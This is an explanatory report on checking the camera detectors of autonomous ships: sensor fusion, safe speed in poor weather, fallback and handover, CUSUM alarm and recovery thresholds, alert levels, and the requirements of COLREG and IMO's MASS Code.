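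In fog, the range fell by 51%, but the simulated vessel slowed by only 19%. Under constant braking, stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so the shorter range should cut the speed by about 30%. Something other than stopping distance, such as engine power, may have limited the vessel's speed in clear weather.

The ranges are uncertain because Shyshova and colleagues derived the sensor curves from graphs in earlier publications rather than measuring the ranges on a vessel. They note that differences in object size, distance and test conditions could have affected the curves. The simulation therefore shows how to choose a speed, but a real ship would need its own measured ranges.

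### What the fusion formula assumes

To get one range from three sensors, the researchers combined the detection probabilities of the lidar (L), radar (R) and camera (C) at each distance:

combined value = (L × R × C) ÷ (L × R × C + (1 − L) × (1 − R) × (1 − C))

If each sensor has a probability of 70%, the result is:

0.343 ÷ (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 93%

The multiplication assumes that the sensors fail independently. In the worst case, when all three miss the same objects, the combined detection probability is 70%, the same as for one sensor. Separate curves for rain and fog account for the weather's average effect, but a heavy burst of rain could still weaken all three sensors at once. The formula would then overestimate the range, and the ship would go too fast.

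The formula also gives the wrong probability for choosing a ship's speed, which requires the chance that the sensors will find an object that is there. Shyshova and colleagues took the formula from work on fault detection, where the inputs are precision, the share of a sensor's reports that are correct. With those inputs and even odds at the start, it gives the chance that an object is real when all three sensors report it. They assume that detection probability can replace precision, but a sensor can find nearly every vessel and still produce many false detections.

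The difference matters when the software discounts a camera. With lidar and radar at 90% each, the formula gives 98.8% without a camera. Adding a camera at 10% lowers the result to 90%, although an extra sensor can't reduce the chance that at least one sensor finds the object. Setting the camera to zero makes the result zero. Software that uses this formula should leave out a failed camera or set the camera's value to 50%, which has the same effect.

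### Slowing down too late

In the simulation, the vessel began to slow only when the weather changed. It travelled 36 metres into the rain (about 6 seconds) and 83 metres into the fog (about 14 seconds) before it reached the permitted speed. Until then, it was moving too fast to guarantee that it could stop within its detection range. Shyshova and colleagues conclude that a ship should slow down before the weather changes, and suggest an early-warning system.

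A disagreement alarm would be far slower. The simulated vessel covers the whole kilometre in under three minutes, which allows only five or six trials at two a minute. A CUSUM needing 23 trials would raise an alarm only after the vessel had travelled more than 4 kilometres.

In bad weather, the ship should therefore set its speed based on visibility readings, rain on the radar and weather forecasts, using detection ranges that engineers measured in advance. The disagreement alarm is better suited to faults that those sources don't reveal, such as a poor software update. If the alarm continues after the lens wash and self-test, the ship should use a shorter detection range in its speed calculation until the crew finds the cause.

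### Why stopping can be dangerous

A slow ship is harder to steer, and wind and current push it further off course. If the 110-metre vessel follows a straight fairway at 12 knots with a 1.5-knot current from the side, it must point about 7° into the current and takes up roughly 25 metres of the fairway's width. At 4 knots, it must point 22° into it and takes up about 52 metres, leaving less room for others to pass.

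If the ship stops completely, the current carries it sideways at 46 metres a minute. From the middle of a fairway 150 metres wide, it would reach the edge in about a minute and a half. Another ship following one nautical mile behind at 12 knots would catch up in five minutes and might have no room to pass. Anchoring doesn't solve the problem, because an anchored ship can block the channel, and the collision regulations require ships to avoid anchoring in a narrow channel if circumstances allow.

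The safest fallback therefore depends on where the ship is:

| Place | Possible fallback |
|---|---|
| Open sea | Slow down on a steady course, or stop well clear of traffic |
| Fairway | Continue at a speed that allows good steering, with a person in control, to a waiting area outside the channel |
| Approach to a berth | Hold position with thrusters if the ship has them, or return to open water while there is still room |

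The designers need to make these choices before the voyage and check that each fallback works without the camera. For example, leaving the channel to anchor among small boats is a poor fallback if only the camera can detect those boats.

The MASS Code, printed in full in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), takes a similar approach. Under the code, a fallback state should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment, and should not itself create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship should have more than one independent fallback state available throughout normal operation.

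### Handing over control

Handing control to a person is often safer than stopping, but the person needs time to understand the situation. At 15 knots, a ship covers half a nautical mile in two minutes. Under the MASS Code, the crew or remote operator should have ample time and enough information to take over. The alert should therefore come while the ship still has room to continue safely. The display should show the missed vessels, the affected part of the view and the results of the self-test.

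An officer on the bridge can look out of the window, but a remote operator may depend on the same camera as the detector. Handing over to that operator then helps with some faults and not others. If a bad software update makes the network miss ships in a sharp image, the operator can still see them. If salt covers the lens, the operator can't see them either, and the ship needs a second camera with a clean lens or a fallback that works with radar and AIS alone.

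### Returning to normal

After an alarm, the software also needs a rule for deciding that the detector has recovered. A total below 7 is not enough to cancel the alarm, because with a detector that still misses 40% of its targets, a few hits in a row could cancel it and a few misses would bring it back. The ship might change speed each time.

Separate thresholds for alarm and recovery prevent this. With windows of 20 trials, for example, six misses could raise the alarm, but the software would accept a recovery only after a window with two misses or fewer. Three to five misses would change nothing. A healthy detector has a 68% chance of meeting the recovery threshold in a given window, while one that still misses 40% of trials has a 0.4% chance.

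A CUSUM with its scores reversed can do the same. Once the crew has cleaned or repaired the camera, a new total starts at zero. Each hit adds 0.41 and each miss subtracts 1.39. The software accepts the recovery when the total reaches 5, which takes at least 13 hits. A healthy detector takes about 22 trials on average, or 11 minutes in steady traffic. A detector that still misses 40% would pass by mistake no more than about once in 148 trials.

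The original total would be slow to show recovery. If it kept running through an hour of degraded operation, it would reach about 37, and a repaired detector would need more than 160 trials to bring it back to zero.

Easy targets should count for less in the recovery test, as they do in the alarm. Using the earlier scores for different targets, the detector would pass with 23 hits on nearby ferries or five on distant ships at dusk. If all the original misses happened at night or in one part of the image, the new trials should include those conditions too.

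A minimum hold time also stops the ship from repeatedly speeding up and slowing down. The vessel in the Duisburg-Essen simulation changed speed four times in one kilometre. If it had slowed down immediately each time but waited 10 minutes before speeding up, the trip would have taken only about 8 seconds longer. It would also have entered the fog at 5.86 metres per second instead of 6.36 and needed 48 metres instead of 83 to slow down.

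Time alone should not count as evidence that the detector has recovered. On a quiet ocean crossing, the 22 trials could take more than five hours. The crew could restore normal operation sooner if they find and fix a clear fault, such as salt on the lens, and confirm that the detector marks the vessels they can see. They should log that decision as their own judgement rather than as a passed recovery test.

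### Alerts that the crew will still trust

With a CUSUM threshold of 7, a ship in steady traffic around the clock gets about two false alarms a week. A remote operator responsible for five such ships would get about ten false alarms a week and, under the earlier assumptions, fewer than one real one. After checking a clean lens ten times, the operator may respond more slowly to the next alarm or silence it. False alarms can therefore delay the response to a real failure even if the monitor detects it quickly.

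An alarm is more useful when it shows the evidence behind it. The message "Camera degraded" gives an officer little to check, but a list of the missed ships with an image of each may let the officer tell in seconds whether the alarm is real. The software should also prompt for a reason when someone clears an alarm. After a few months, engineers could use those reasons to work out how many alarms were real and which false ones they could prevent.

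Ships already have a standard way to rank alerts. IMO's *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Integrated Navigation Systems (INS)* (2007), which covers systems that combine radar, charts, AIS and other equipment on shared displays, uses three levels. A caution is a steady visual message that needs no acknowledgement. A warning is for a condition that is not yet dangerous but could become so. An alarm requires immediate attention and action.

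The camera check could use those levels as follows:

- **Caution:** the monitor has had too few trials and cannot judge the detector's condition.
- **Warning:** the CUSUM total has reached 7.
- **Alarm:** the detector keeps missing a close vessel on a collision course, or the ship can no longer rely on a camera that its automatic navigation needs.

Under the standard, an unacknowledged warning becomes an alarm after 60 seconds unless the user or another equipment rule sets a different time. If someone temporarily silences an alarm without acknowledging it, the sound normally returns after 30 seconds. A minor camera warning can therefore become a loud interruption, which is another reason to wash the lens and run the self-test first.

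The standard also recommends no more than one alert per situation, where practicable. Heavy rain could otherwise produce separate messages about radar clutter, missed camera detections and too few trials. One message saying that rain has reduced the range of both radar and camera would be more useful.

### Lookout, safe speed and integrity monitoring

Rule 5 of the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREG) requires every ship, with or without a camera detector, to keep a proper lookout at all times by sight and hearing and by all other available means that suit the conditions. When the detector degrades, the ship loses one of those means and the crew must make up for it, for example by posting an extra lookout.

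Rule 6 requires a safe speed, which depends on visibility, traffic, the ship's ability to stop and turn, and other conditions. Ships with radar must also consider that radar may not detect small vessels far enough away. That limitation matters more when the camera is unreliable. Rule 7 warns against assumptions based on scanty information, especially from radar, so an empty radar screen is not enough to rule out a kayak. None of these rules sets a permitted miss rate or a method for testing a camera.

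The integrated navigation standard comes closest to the camera check. Under this standard, software should check data against independent data from at least one other sensor or source, if available. If the comparison fails or isn't possible, the software should warn the crew and keep those data out of automatic control. A system that shows both radar and AIS targets should also be able to match them so that each can help monitor the other.

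The standard dates from before camera detectors were common, and it requires approved backups for position, heading, speed, radar and charts, but not for cameras. Its integrity rule suits a ship's heading, which two compasses can measure at once. If applied literally to a camera, the rule could stop an automatic system from avoiding a kayak that neither radar nor AIS confirms. A better rule for cameras would assess the detector's health separately from the evidence for each object, so that a single unconfirmed detection could still make the ship slow down.

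The standard is stricter about recovery, requiring a person to confirm the return to normal operation after a fallback. A camera monitor could follow the same rule by notifying the officer when the recovery total reaches 5 and leaving the decision to them.

### Degraded and fallback states in the MASS Code

The MASS Code took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is not mandatory and uses "should" throughout. It applies to cargo ships under SOLAS, the main international safety convention, so it doesn't cover passenger ferries. It is less clear whether it covers a crewed ship where the detector only assists the officer. More automation alone doesn't bring a ship under the Code, but autonomous technology that supports or replaces the crew's work can.

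The Code distinguishes the operational design domain of one system from the operational envelope of the whole ship, which covers the ship's capabilities and limits. Each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is within its own domain. If a system leaves its domain but the ship can still operate within its envelope, the ship is in a degraded state. The ship enters a fallback state only when it can't stay within the envelope.

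The same camera fault could therefore lead to different responses. On an open-sea route where the approved plan doesn't rely on the camera, a failing detector would put the ship in a degraded state. In a harbour full of small boats, the plan might require a working camera, so the ship would have to hand over control or enter its fallback state. The designers should specify those limits for each part of the voyage.

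The Code's risk assessment should also cover foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. Heavy rain is one example, since a fallback that depends on radar may fail in the same rain that disables the camera.

IMO's list of events that should produce an alert includes entering a fallback state, an equipment failure that significantly increases the risk, and a critical system that has left its design domain or is about to leave it. A degraded camera detector would fit the last description on a ship that relies on it to navigate. Like the integrated navigation standard, the Code is meant to produce one alert per situation.

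Ships should store their data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct their operations and automated decisions. Thirty days is long enough to investigate a recent alarm but too short to compare one winter with the next, so the monitor's trial results are worth keeping for years.

An earlier draft was more specific about records, with bracketed wording that would have had the navigation system automatically store the time of any degraded operation or fallback. In *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and IACS, an association of classification societies, proposed deleting this wording. They argued that the general section on data logging already covered the point, and suggested mentioning fallback states there. The adopted logging section includes neither the bracketed wording nor the suggested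 mention of fallback states. It calls for data to support "performance, failure and incident analysis". That could reasonably include camera alarms, though the section doesn't name them.

The same group proposed giving port and coastal states access to the data on request. The adopted text mentions only the ship's flag administration and marine investigation authorities.

### Approval and the next version of the Code

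Under the Code, a flag state can let a recognised organisation issue a ship's certificate. Classification societies, which set technical rules for ships and inspect them, often issue these certificates. Kei (2026), a vice president of the classification society ABS, describes autonomy in *MASS Momentum* as a continuum that still relies on people on board or ashore. This view supports planning for a handover but doesn't provide a threshold or test for a camera detector.

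The Code also refers designers to IACS's requirements for computer-based systems. The Code calls for an extra survey after major changes to autonomous systems, which may include software updates that affect stability or compatibility. A shipowner who responds to an alarm by installing a new network or going back to an old one should therefore ask the society whether the change needs a survey.

Nothing in COLREG, the integrated navigation standard or the MASS Code requires a ship to compare its camera detector with radar and AIS. The check would be one way to meet the Code's broader aim that a system should detect when it is outside its design domain. A flag state could still require it when approving a particular ship, because the Code leaves that state and the applicant to agree on the evaluation criteria. Class rules may also go further, so the owner should check those that apply to the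 ship.

The Code will probably change before it becomes mandatory. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, to enter into force on 1 January 2032. Before then, it plans to collect data from ships that use the current version. Its safety committee is due to begin work on the framework for this data collection at its next session. According to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), that session runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, so it has not yet produced any decisions.
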